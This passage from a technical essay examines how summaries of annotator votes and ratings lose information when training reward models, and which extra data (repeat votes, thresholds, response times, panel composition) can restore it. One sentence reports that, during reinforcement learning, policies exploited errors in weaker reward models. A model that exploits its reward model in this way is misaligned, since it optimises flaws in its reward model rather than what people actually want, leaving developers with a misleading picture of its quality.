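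Nash learning from human feedback, a rival method, avoids this failure. It looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half the votes, on average, against any other mix the KL limit allows. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, however the developer samples the pairs. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to overlapping groups of users by serving different mixes to different people, which requires knowing each person's groups. They tested this on human ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

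Kim and colleagues object to both Borda and Nash learning because a bare majority can decide every output. If 51% of people prefer y1 and 49% prefer y2, both methods always produce y1 when there is no KL limit. Kim and colleagues would rather have each response appear roughly in proportion to the number of people who like it best, but pairwise votes are not enough to work out those numbers. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pairwise vote is tied. Every vote is also tied if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, but the favourites are then B and C instead of A and C. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate which population shares are compatible with the votes and choose a policy that gives each group at least some representation.

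Shirali and colleagues concede that the choice of target is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight. The choice also affects how honestly people vote. Under Borda count, annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last. When ratings are averaged, annotators can gain by exaggerating. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to pull the overall rating towards their own view. They propose charging annotators according to how their reports affect the result, so that honesty becomes the best strategy.

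## Does the mean rating of a group of annotators escape the problem with votes?

It does if annotators use the rating scale the same way. A vote shows only which response an annotator prefers, but ratings also show by how much, so the mean rating of a response estimates its average reward directly. In practice some annotators are more generous than others, and the step from 3 to 4 may reflect a larger difference in reward than the step from 0 to 1. Either problem can change which response has the higher mean, and a developer who sees only the means usually cannot correct for it.

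### When the mean loses nothing

Suppose that n annotators share one reward function and rate the same response, each with independent Gaussian noise of known standard deviation σ. Their ratings are Z1, …, Zn, with mean Z̄. The probability of these ratings depends on the reward r only through the sum of squared errors, which splits into two parts:

Σ (Z_i − r)² = Σ (Z_i − Z̄)² + n · (Z̄ − r)²

The first part measures how much the annotators disagree and does not depend on r. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 therefore give the same information about the reward as ratings of 2, 3 and 4. Statisticians call the mean a *sufficient statistic* in this case, because the individual ratings add no information about r once the mean is known. A majority label loses information about r even in this case.

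The equation also shows how to weight panels of different sizes. Since the first part is fixed, training on every individual rating with squared error is the same as minimising

L(r) = Σ_s n_s · (Y_s − r(X_s))²

where Y_s is the mean from panel s and n_s is its size. A mean of nine ratings counts nine times as much as a single rating. The weights should rise more slowly if the whole panel can be wrong together, or if the reward model cannot represent something that the whole panel noticed. If such shared errors have variance ω², the right weight is 1/(ω² + σ²/n). With σ² = 1 and ω² = 0.25, a panel of 16 deserves four times the weight of a single annotator, not 16 times.

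If the publisher leaves out the panel sizes, the developer has to weight all means equally. This reduces only precision, because the expected mean is r whatever the panel size, whereas with majority labels an unknown panel size leaves the reward gaps undetermined. The loss of precision can still be large. If half of the panels have one member and half have nine, equal weighting gives the precision of panels with 1.8 members (the harmonic mean of 1 and 9), although the average panel has five. The developer would do better to discard all the single ratings, but cannot tell which they are.

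The mean's sufficiency depends on the noise being Gaussian and equal for everyone. If large errors are more common, as with Laplace noise, the mean of a large panel keeps only half of the information in the ratings, and the median would be a better summary. The mean also loses information when some annotators are more careful than others. If one annotator has a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and another has 2, the mean of their ratings has an error variance of 1.06, more than four times that of the careful annotator alone. A developer who had the individual ratings and could tell which annotator was careful would give that person's ratings more weight.

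### Averaging before or after the curve

Now let annotators want different things. If the panel is a random sample and everyone reports their own reward plus noise, the expected mean rating of a response is

E_u[r_u(x, y)]

which is the average reward. The impossibility theorem for anonymous votes does not apply, because ratings go into the average at full strength, without first passing through the logistic curve.

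Shirali and colleagues give an example in which this changes the result. Three equally common types of people judge summaries of different lengths. Type A strongly prefers long summaries, type B strongly prefers short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones.

| Summary | Type A's reward | Type B's reward | Type C's reward | Mean rating | Average share of votes against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
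| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

When people compare medium with short, types A and C each choose medium 73% of the time and type B chooses it 5% of the time, an average of 50.3%. Medium wins narrowly, although its mean rating is a third of a point lower than the others'. Without noise, it would beat each of the others by two votes to one.

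The difference affects what the trained model writes. Suppose the reference policy produces all three lengths equally often and τ is 0.1. The optimal policy for the average reward then writes a medium summary about 2% of the time, while a policy trained on the votes does so 36% of the time.

Ratings also require less data here. A developer would need about 100,000 votes on one pair to distinguish 50.3% from an even split at two standard errors. With the same noise in each score, about 250 people rating both summaries would be enough to show that medium has the lower average reward.

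Small panels often miss a minority with strong opinions. If 10% of people find a response offensive, a panel of three will include none of them 73% of the time. Each panel's mean can be far off, but the errors average out over many panels, so the reward model still converges to the average reward. This only works if the publisher averages all the ratings. HelpSteer2 kept only the three ratings most in agreement, so ratings of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 would leave a mean of 4 instead of 2.4.

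### Lenient and strict annotators

The result above requires everyone to report on a common scale. Suppose instead that annotator u adds a personal amount λ_u to every rating, positive for a lenient person and negative for a strict one. In the example below, all three annotators agree about the rewards, and there is no noise. Ana adds 2 to every score, Ben subtracts 2 and Chloe adds nothing.

| Response | Reward | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Chloe's rating | Published mean |
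|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | – | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 2 | – | 4 |

B has the highest mean because Ana rated it and Ben did not. Anyone who knows which ratings came from the same person can correct this. Chloe rated A one point above B, Ana rated B one point above C, and Ben rated A two points above C, so the order is A, B, C. An anonymous code for each annotator would be enough to make this correction.

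A pairwise choice by one person needs no such correction. It depends on the difference between that person's two scores,

(r1 + λ_u) − (r2 + λ_u) = r1 − r2

and the leniency cancels. It also cancels from published means if the same panel rates both responses to a prompt, because the panel's average leniency then becomes a constant for that prompt, which does not affect the optimal policy. *HelpSteer2-Preference* explains that annotators saw both responses to a prompt and rated each one, so most of their leniency should cancel. Some may remain if the three ratings that survived filtering came from different people for the two responses.

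When different panels rate the two responses and annotators are assigned at random, differences in leniency add noise to the comparison. If leniency varies between people as much as their errors do, the developer needs twice as many ratings as with a shared panel.

Annotators also differ in how widely they spread their scores, and this affects the mean even when the same panel rates everything. Someone who uses the whole scale has more influence on the mean than someone who stays near the middle. In the summary-length example, medium would have the highest mean rating if type C annotators spread their scores more than twice as widely as the other types.

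*HelpSteer3-Preference* contains a possible case of this. Its annotators scored the strength of each preference from −3 to 3. Annotators hired through Scale AI handled general, scientific and coding prompts, and their overall preferences clustered around −2 and 2. Those hired through another vendor, Translated, handled multilingual prompts, and theirs clustered around 0. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. A developer who takes the numbers literally assumes the second explanation. If the first is right, the reward model will exaggerate the gaps on coding prompts relative to multilingual ones, and no single τ will correct both.

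### Correcting for scale use

Organisers of scientific conferences face the same problem with reviewers. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulates 100 reviewers, each with their own slope and offset, who each score three of 100 papers. In these simulations, estimating the slopes and offsets from the scores alone reduced the error substantially.

Results with real reviewers have been less encouraging. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, programme chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". They write that such corrections may fail because people's scales are often not linearly related, and because a reviewer with only a few papers provides too little data to estimate even a linear relationship. Many researchers have concluded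 that only the order of each person's scores is worth using.

Wang and Shah prove that this claim is too strong. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reads one paper, assigned at random. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.9 and the worse one scores 0.1. If the strict reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.3 and the worse one scores 0.7. Always picking the paper with the higher score is therefore no better than tossing a coin, but the gap between the scores is larger when that pick is right (0.8 rather than 0.4).

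This is no accident of the numbers. The better paper's lead in one assignment plus its lead in the other equals the sum of the two reviewers' own gaps between the papers, which is always positive. If one lead is negative, the other must therefore be larger. Wang and Shah's method trusts the higher score with a probability that increases with the gap g, for example

½ · (1 + g/(1 + g))

In this example it is right 54% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss. But it doesn't require knowing anyone's identity, and it assumes nothing about anyone's scale except that better papers get higher scores.

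Kagrecha and colleagues measured how much more a developer can learn from each person's scores. They had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and used the answers of up to 20 of them to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19. One method took the share of answers at each point and moved it towards a typical distribution. The other was a neural network that received each person's score separately, always in the same order. To reach the same accuracy, the network needed 54% fewer people on the 11-point scale and 44% fewer when the researchers merged the scores into five categories. With yes-or-no answers, it needed about 17 people, compared with 18 for simple averaging.

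Kagrecha and colleagues' explanation is that an exact score reveals more about the person who gave it. A −5 from a usually harsh rater suggests that others will be less negative, but a bare "no" doesn't show how negative the rater was. With measures of accuracy closer to reward-model training, the saving on the five-point scale was 29%. Training the network also requires extra ratings, so the total saving would be 20% in their example of a project with 10,000 items. They did not train a reward model on the improved summaries. Opinions about family dinners and politics also probably vary more than opinions about whether code works.

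### Are the steps of the scale equal?

Even if everybody uses the scale identically, averaging assumes that its steps are equal. In the summary-length example, suppose that annotators report the rewards 0, 1 and 4 as ratings, but that the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2.5. Short and long summaries then each have an average reward of 0.83, and medium comes first. Short and long beat medium only if a rating of 4 is more than three times as far above 0 in true reward as a rating of 1 is.

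A general formula shows which rankings are at risk. Let v_k be the true worth of rating k on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference in average worth between responses A and B is

Σ (v_k − v_(k−1)) · [P(A gets at least k) − P(B gets at least k)], summed over k from 1 to 4

If the bracket has the same sign for every k, changing the step sizes cannot reverse the ranking. For short against medium, the bracket is −67 percentage points at k = 1 and +33 points at the other three steps, so the ranking depends on the step sizes. A developer needs the distribution of ratings to check the signs, so a published mean is not enough.

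Economists have argued about this problem in surveys of happiness. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, contend that such data can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. They are stricter than the formula above because they also allow people who give the same answer to differ. With three categories and no assumption about how happiness is distributed, group A is certain to be at least as happy as group B only if three conditions hold:

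- Nobody in A chooses the lowest category.
- Nobody in B chooses the highest.
- The share of A in the highest category is at least the share of B in the middle one.

Their companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (2018), examines nine well-known findings and reports that the data never met these conditions.

Researchers often assume instead that happiness follows a normal distribution in each group. Bond and Lang show that the ranking is then secure only if the groups have exactly equal variances. Stretching the top of the scale exponentially, with strength c, turns a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s² into one with mean

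exp(cμ + c²s²/2)

A larger spread now raises the mean. If group A has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1, while group B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.4, B has the higher transformed mean once c exceeds 1. Similarly, stretching the top of the rating scale would favour a response that divides annotators over one that everyone finds acceptable, and stretching the bottom would do the opposite. Bond and Lang reversed the usual result in all nine areas with transformations that they consider plausible. Whenever they could test whether groups reported their happiness in the same way, they rejected that assumption.

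Defenders of numerical ratings reply that the way people use scales rules out most of these transformations. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from three countries to study how reported feelings relate to later decisions. According to Kaiser's later summary, the likelihood of leaving a job or a home changes almost linearly with satisfaction. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, found that no plausible transformation would reverse the results for many demographic variables in German data.

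*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to space the points of a life-satisfaction scale along a line to match what they had meant by their answers. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value, so 0 means equal steps and 1 means that a single step covers the whole scale. Their preferred estimate of the average is 0.17. They then reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing and found that a plausible degree of unevenness could reverse the sign of about 25% of the results. Allowing any degree of unevenness raised the figure to about 60%.

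By this measure the summary-length example is fragile. On a five-point scale, medium catches up if the step from 0 to 1 covers a third of the scale instead of a quarter and the other three steps are equal. That is an unevenness of only 0.11. The comparison with 0.17 is rough, because Kaiser and Lepinteur used an 11-point scale for a different question. They also found that people's deviations were largely idiosyncratic, so some should cancel out in a panel's mean.

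Their other main finding is that relative magnitudes, such as how much unemployment matters compared with income, changed considerably even under mild unevenness. This is less reassuring for reward models. Policy training depends on relative magnitudes as well as on order, since finding the optimal policy means weighing a large improvement on one quality against small losses on others.

One remedy is to estimate the step sizes. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" as ordered categories and learn the reward gaps at which annotators move from one label to the next. On new data, their models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. As in Bradley-Terry, the assumed noise sets the unit of reward. The method also needs a category for each label, and an unrounded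 average of several labels doesn't belong to any category.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes giving the labels a numerical meaning in the instructions. Annotators would choose "slightly better" if they thought 75% of people would prefer the response. If their guesses are right on average, the mean label estimates the vote share. This makes clear what the numbers mean but brings back the problem with votes, since a 75% share does not reveal how much anyone cares.

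### Comparing reward models trained on ratings and on choices

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares ratings with choices directly. NVIDIA had annotators rate the responses in HelpSteer2 and choose between them, then trained versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse response. In the "weighted" rows, the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair is multiplied by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3.

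| Training | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Choices, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| Choices, weighted | 92.7% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 96.7% |

Ratings did as well as choices, even though the test consisted only of choices. The 0.3-point difference between ratings and weighted choices is too small to mean much. The gain from weighting suggests that how strongly people prefer a response is useful information, which ordinary pairwise training leaves out.

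Combining the two formats worked best, probably because each records something the other misses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But each score from the model trained on ratings can be interpreted on its own. The scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful", so a developer can select training data with a fixed threshold. The best combined model's scores had no such fixed meaning and ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark.

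Both kinds of label in the experiment were already group summaries, so it does not compare summaries with individual judgements. For the choices, NVIDIA again averaged the three scores most in agreement, then rounded to a whole number and dropped the 22% of pairs that came out at zero. These included pairs where two people slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. This filtering removed much of the disagreement that would make votes and ratings differ. The benchmark, RewardBench, is also dated, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* calls it no longer relevant for the strongest models, since the best ones score above 95% and some questions contain giveaways, such as correct mathematical answers being formatted differently from incorrect ones.

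Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a stronger case for numerical feedback. They note that nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Bradley-Terry training would therefore assign both pairs equally large reward gaps. They prove that no method that learns only which response people prefer can always find the best available model, because this information doesn't show which improvements to give up when a model cannot have them all.

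For their own dataset, they asked annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one. This took only about 6% to 10% longer than choosing, and gave over 25,000 judgements. Whitfill and Slocum then trained models so that the reward gap matched the stated amount w:

(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) − w)²

These models did better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, than models trained on choices alone. Their squared error in predicting the amounts for new pairs was also 56% lower. Part of that gap may come from a difference in units, because ordinary pairwise training does not tie rewards to money.

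Asking about the difference between two responses removes the effect of leniency, but not differences in how freely people spend imaginary money. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This gives everyone a similar influence, but it treats a person who cares little about any of the responses like one who cares a great deal. It also requires knowing which amounts came from the same person, so a developer who received only the panel's mean amount for each pair could not make this adjustment.

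## What extra information would restore what a summary loses?

Fairly small additions can restore much of the information a summary loses. A developer who knows which votes came from the same person, how long each choice took or who sat on each panel can estimate quantities that votes and averages alone don't determine. But each addition requires its own assumption, and most of the evidence that these methods work comes from simulations.

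### Asking the same person twice

Suppose that a panel splits evenly between two responses. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that very different situations can produce this result:

- Every annotator finds the choice hard and might answer differently tomorrow.
- Half of the annotators firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form demands an answer, so everyone picks at random.

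A developer might treat the first case as noise, give different people different answers in the second, and ask for more information in the third. But the developer cannot tell from the vote share alone which case applies.

To see why, score a vote for y1 as +1 and a vote for y2 as −1. An annotator with no preference has a hidden answer of 0, which the form turns into +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let m be the average hidden answer that one annotator would give over many repetitions of the same question. Three quantities then describe the pair:

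- μ, the average direction of preference, is the mean of m across annotators.
- δ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m across annotators.
- α, the undecided share, is how often the hidden answer is 0.

The vote share for y1 is (1 + μ)/2, so it identifies μ. However, δ and α can still take any non-negative values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and δ ≤ 1 − α − μ². In all three cases above, μ is 0, but (δ, α) is (0, 0) in the first, (1, 0) in the second, and (0, 1) in the third.

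A second vote from the same person identifies δ. Call the two votes Y and Y′. If the person's chance errors are independent, the expected product of the votes is m² for that person, and averaging over people gives

δ = E[Y · Y′] − μ² = Cov(Y, Y′)

The difference between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator, asked the same question twice, gives different answers is δ/2. When half the annotators firmly prefer each response, two annotators disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves, so δ is 1. In the other two cases, annotators contradict themselves as often as they disagree with each other, so δ is 0. A "no preference" button distinguishes those two cases, because α is the share of annotators who press it.

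The main weakness is the assumption that repeated answers are independent. If unsure annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, an undecided panel looks like a firmly divided one. It is also optimistic to assume that people with no preference are equally likely to answer +1 or −1. If they tend to pick whichever response they see first, even μ is wrong.

Repeats can also require a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to sort one pair into the three cases with 95% confidence, and both δ and α lie at least 0.1 from the cut-offs. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee then requires about 61,000 ordinary votes, 15,000 repeated pairs of votes and 960 votes with an abstention button. This guarantee is very conservative. In their simulations, 512 ordinary votes and at most 64 observations of each of the other two kinds were enough to sort the questions reliably. Even that is far more than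 the three to five annotators per item in most preference datasets, so a developer would have to pool data across similar pairs.

Even then, a high δ does not explain why people disagree. They may hold different values, or they may have read the instructions differently.

### Correcting a reward model with linked choices

Persistent disagreement measures how much choice probabilities vary between people, whereas a developer who wants the average reward needs to know how much the rewards vary. Shirali and colleagues use linked choices to get part of the way there. Let Δ_u be annotator u's reward gap between y1 and y2, and let Δ̄ be the average gap. A Taylor expansion of the vote share around Δ̄ gives

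E_u[logistic(Δ_u)] ≈ logistic(Δ̄) + ½ · logistic″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ_u)

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. The corrected version adds the second, with the variance estimated by

Var(Δ_u) ≈ Var(p_u) / logistic′(Δ̄)²

where p_u is the probability that annotator u chooses y1. In the notation above, Var(p_u) is δ/4.

Shirali and colleagues propose training a second model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person, to predict how likely that person is to make a given choice in both. Applying this model to two copies of one comparison gives the average of p_u², from which the variance follows. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, which avoids the problem of people remembering their first answer, but the method relies on the model to generalise from different questions to identical ones.

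In the earlier example of summary lengths, medium summaries have an average reward one third of a point below short ones, so a model that ignores disagreement predicts that they will win 41.7% of votes, but they win 50.3%. The correction raises the predicted share to 45.3%, which closes less than half of the gap, so training would still rate medium summaries too highly. Multiplying the correction by 2.4 would close the gap in this case.

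Shirali and colleagues also tested corrections stronger than the theory suggests, in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of people. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, although the average reward was highest on either side of it. The corrected version favoured the better responses at the theoretical strength, and stronger corrections brought it closer to the optimal policy.

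Ranking more responses at a time may also help. Saravanan and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) showed, for their model, that rankings of three responses can identify how preferences vary across a population but two-way choices cannot.

### Two quality thresholds

Annotators could also say whether each response is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that two such labels can identify both how good a response is and how much its score varies.

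They start from a reward model that predicts a mean r and a standard deviation s for each response, so that a divisive joke can have a larger s than a plain fact. With Gaussian scores, the probability that y1 beats y2 is

Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²))

Comparisons cannot identify r and s because they leave both the overall level and the unit of measurement undetermined, as in ordinary pairwise training with an unknown noise level.

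Now let q1 and q2 be the probabilities that a response's score exceeds two thresholds, t1 and t2. These give two equations in two unknowns:

Φ⁻¹(q1) = (r − t1)/s
Φ⁻¹(q2) = (r − t2)/s

The solution is

s = (t2 − t1) / (Φ⁻¹(q1) − Φ⁻¹(q2)), r = t1 + s · Φ⁻¹(q1)

Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 3. If 93% of a response's scores exceed 1 and 31% exceed 3, its mean is 2.5 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 77% and 40%, the mean is again 2.5 but the standard deviation is 2. Comparisons between the two responses would split evenly.

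If the scores come from a random panel, r is the average reward, so two published shares per response would be enough to identify it. This works only if opinions are normally distributed and everyone applies the same thresholds. A small minority with extreme views breaks the normality assumption. Suppose 90% of people score a response around 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it −7.5. The shares above the thresholds are 90% and 45%, which imply a mean of 2.8. The true mean is 1.95. The estimate is too high because the shares don't show how far below the thresholds the minority's scores are.

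Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. None came with threshold labels, so the researchers generated them from the scores of an existing reward model or of language models acting as judges. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training | MultiPref | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% |
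| Bradley-Terry on majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Mean and spread, no thresholds | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean and spread, two thresholds | 78.4% to 82.1% | 79.9% to 83.8% |

Predicting a spread without thresholds helped little or not at all, as the theory implies. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, PPE-P. Among the models trained on MultiPref, two of the three threshold versions scored below the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares.

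The threshold models also performed better in reinforcement learning. Results with the plain mean-and-spread model and the majority-label model soon deteriorated because the policy exploited their errors. When choosing the best of several responses, subtracting a multiple of s from r worked better than using r alone. Another reward model judged the results in both tests.

These results do not establish that identification caused the improvement, because the threshold labels contained information from a stronger model that the competing methods were not given. A fixed scoring model also gives a response the same score every time, so its labels contain no information about how much people disagree. A proper test would use threshold labels from human panels and give the competing methods equally informative data.

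### Response times

People tend to choose quickly when they value two options very differently and slowly when they value them about equally. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate the average reward from anonymous votes, even if each person votes only once. The impossibility theorem for anonymous votes does not apply, because the developer also sees how long each vote took.

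They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, which works as follows:

1. The evidence starts at zero and moves at random, with an average speed v equal to the annotator's reward gap between y1 and y2.
2. If the evidence reaches +b first, the annotator chooses y1. If it reaches −b first, the annotator chooses y2.
3. The response time is how long the evidence takes to reach either boundary.

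Cautious people have a high b, so they decide slowly and consistently. The probability of choosing y1 is logistic(2bv), so ignoring decision times reduces the model to Bradley-Terry.

The estimator scores each choice Z_i as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time t_i, and takes the average:

(1/n) Σ Z_i · w_b(t_i)

Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth weight function for which the expected value of Z · w_b(T) is exactly v, whatever v is. With c_k = (2k + 1)b and both sums running over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it is

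w_b(t) = Σ (c_k²/t − 1) · exp(−c_k²/(2t)) / Σ (−1)^k · c_k · exp(−c_k²/(2t))

The weight on a vote is close to b/t − 1/b for fast choices and falls towards zero for slow ones. Each person's weighted vote equals their own reward gap on average, so the mean over a mixed population equals the average gap.

In the earlier example, 10% of people find response y2 offensive and prefer the alternative, y1, by 10.5, while everyone else prefers y2 by 0.5. If b is ½, these gaps have the same meaning as in the Bradley-Terry model.

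| | Slight preference for y2 | Strong preference for y1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 90% | 10% |
| Average response time | 0.245 | 0.048 |
| Lead of preferred response in votes | 24 points | 100 points |
| Average weight | 2.04 | 10.5 |
| Contribution to the estimate | 0.45 for y2 | 1.05 for y1 |

The estimate favours y1 by 0.6, which is the true average gap, although y2 wins 56% of the votes.

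In practice the developer also has to estimate b. To do this, Echenique and colleagues average e^(−λt) over all response times, which gives the fastest responses the most weight. As λ grows, the negative logarithm of this average, divided by √(2λ), approaches b. Comparing the results for λ and 4λ removes most of the remaining bias, but the estimate still converges slowly because very fast choices are rare.

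The method assumes that all annotators share the same b. If they do not, the estimate of b converges to the lowest value in the population. The method then gives too little weight to cautious people's preferences. If caution differs only between known groups, such as users of two annotation interfaces, a developer can estimate a separate b for each group.

Reading time is probably a bigger obstacle for language models. A delay that is the same for everyone can be subtracted, but random delays remain an open problem. Someone comparing two long essays may spend several minutes reading and a few seconds deciding, and reading speeds vary widely. Echenique and colleagues suggest adding response length as a feature in the reward, which could account for part of the effect.

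In simulations with up to a million choices, the response-time method's error kept falling, while Bradley-Terry's levelled off. Echenique and colleagues also tested both methods on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a small reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each participant. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate pointed in nearly the same direction as the target (a cosine similarity of about 0.998). Bradley-Terry was also close, levelling off at 0.993 to 0.994. The experiment involved only two features, amount and delay, and no text. Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times, although doing so would cost little.

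### Knowing who was on the panel

Suppose two panels rate the same response on a scale from 1 to 5. The first consists of 80% type A and 20% type B and gives a mean of 4.0. The second consists of 30% type A and 70% type B and gives a mean of 3.0. If a and b are the mean ratings of the two types, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 4.0
0.3a + 0.7b = 3.0

The solution is a = 4.4 and b = 2.4. The developer can now calculate the mean for a population with any mix of the two types, or train a separate reward model for each type, without seeing any individual ratings.

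With more than two panels, the same calculation becomes a regression of panel means on panel composition. Social scientists call it Goodman regression, after Leo Goodman, who described it in the 1950s. As with sets that mix responses from different systems, the composition must be unrelated to differences between panels in how each type rates. Panel size must also be unrelated to those differences. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, note that Goodman warned against taking such a condition for granted.

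Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate the danger with the 1968 American presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with many Black residents, so the regression would suggest that Black voters supported him. In a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters said they had supported him. White voters were more likely to support Wallace where more of their neighbours were Black.

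Something similar could happen if two vendors recruit the panels. Suppose the first vendor's training makes all its annotators half a point more lenient. Without that half point, the first panel's mean would be 3.5, and the types' means would be 3.7 and 2.7. The true difference between the types is then 1 point instead of 2. A third panel offers a partial check, since a 60/40 mix should have a mean of 3.6 if the original solution is right. But if leniency rises in proportion to the share of type A, all three means still fit the original solution, even though it is wrong.

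Controlling for the vendor would remove this error if each vendor supplied panels with several different mixes of annotator types. Developers who assemble their own panels can do better by drawing annotators at random from each type and assigning them at random to panels with deliberately different mixes, which makes the condition hold by design.

The mixes should differ as much as possible. The estimated difference between the types is the difference between the panel means divided by the difference in composition, here (4.0 − 3.0)/(0.8 − 0.3). If the mixes were 55/45 and 45/55, the divisor would be only 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in one panel's mean would change the estimate by one point.

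Even without any assumption about how ratings vary between panels, the rating scale places some limits on each type's mean. In the first panel, type A's mean must lie between 3.75 and 4.75, but type B's could be anywhere from 1 to 5. *Monotone Ecological Inference* derives narrower limits by assuming only the direction in which composition and outcomes are related within each type. However, *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) reports very wide limits for gaps in pass rates. A similar assumption about direction narrowed them only slightly, and the data contradicted the stronger assumption that individuals behave alike across groups.

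Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested several methods on election data for which they knew the right answers. All the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups voted and to underestimate how many people voted for different parties on the same ballot.

Knowing each group's composition can help with votes as well as ratings. The developer can regress group vote shares on composition to estimate each type's vote share, use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each share into a reward gap, and then average the gaps. This works only if people of the same type share one reward function. It is also imprecise for strong preferences, because vote shares of 1% and 0.1% are hard to tell apart but correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9.

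### What market shares can reveal

Economists face the same problem when they estimate demand as arises with votes. They may know each car's share of sales in every city without knowing who bought which car. Berry and Haile (2014), in *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data*, prove that market-level data can identify demand even when tastes vary from buyer to buyer. The information comes from differences between markets. If a car loses many buyers when its price rises slightly, those buyers must have been close to choosing something else.

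Prices must also vary for reasons unrelated to the product's hidden qualities. A car may be expensive because it is good, so economists look for other influences on its price, such as the cost of materials. *Uniformly Consistent Semi-nonparametric Demand Estimation with Micro-Data* (2026) summarises further conditions, including that the variation covers a wide enough range and that each set of market shares corresponds to only one set of underlying product values. Berry and Haile's later paper, *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data*, shows that linking individual buyers' characteristics to their choices greatly reduces the need for such outside influences on price.

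Responses have no prices, but a developer could add something similar. Suppose annotators choose between y1 with a bonus worth m and y2 without one, where the developer varies m at random and a negative m is a penalty. Let S(m) be the vote share of y1. If chance errors average zero, the average reward gap in favour of y1 is

∫ S(−m) dm − ∫ (1 − S(m)) dm, with both integrals over m from 0 to infinity

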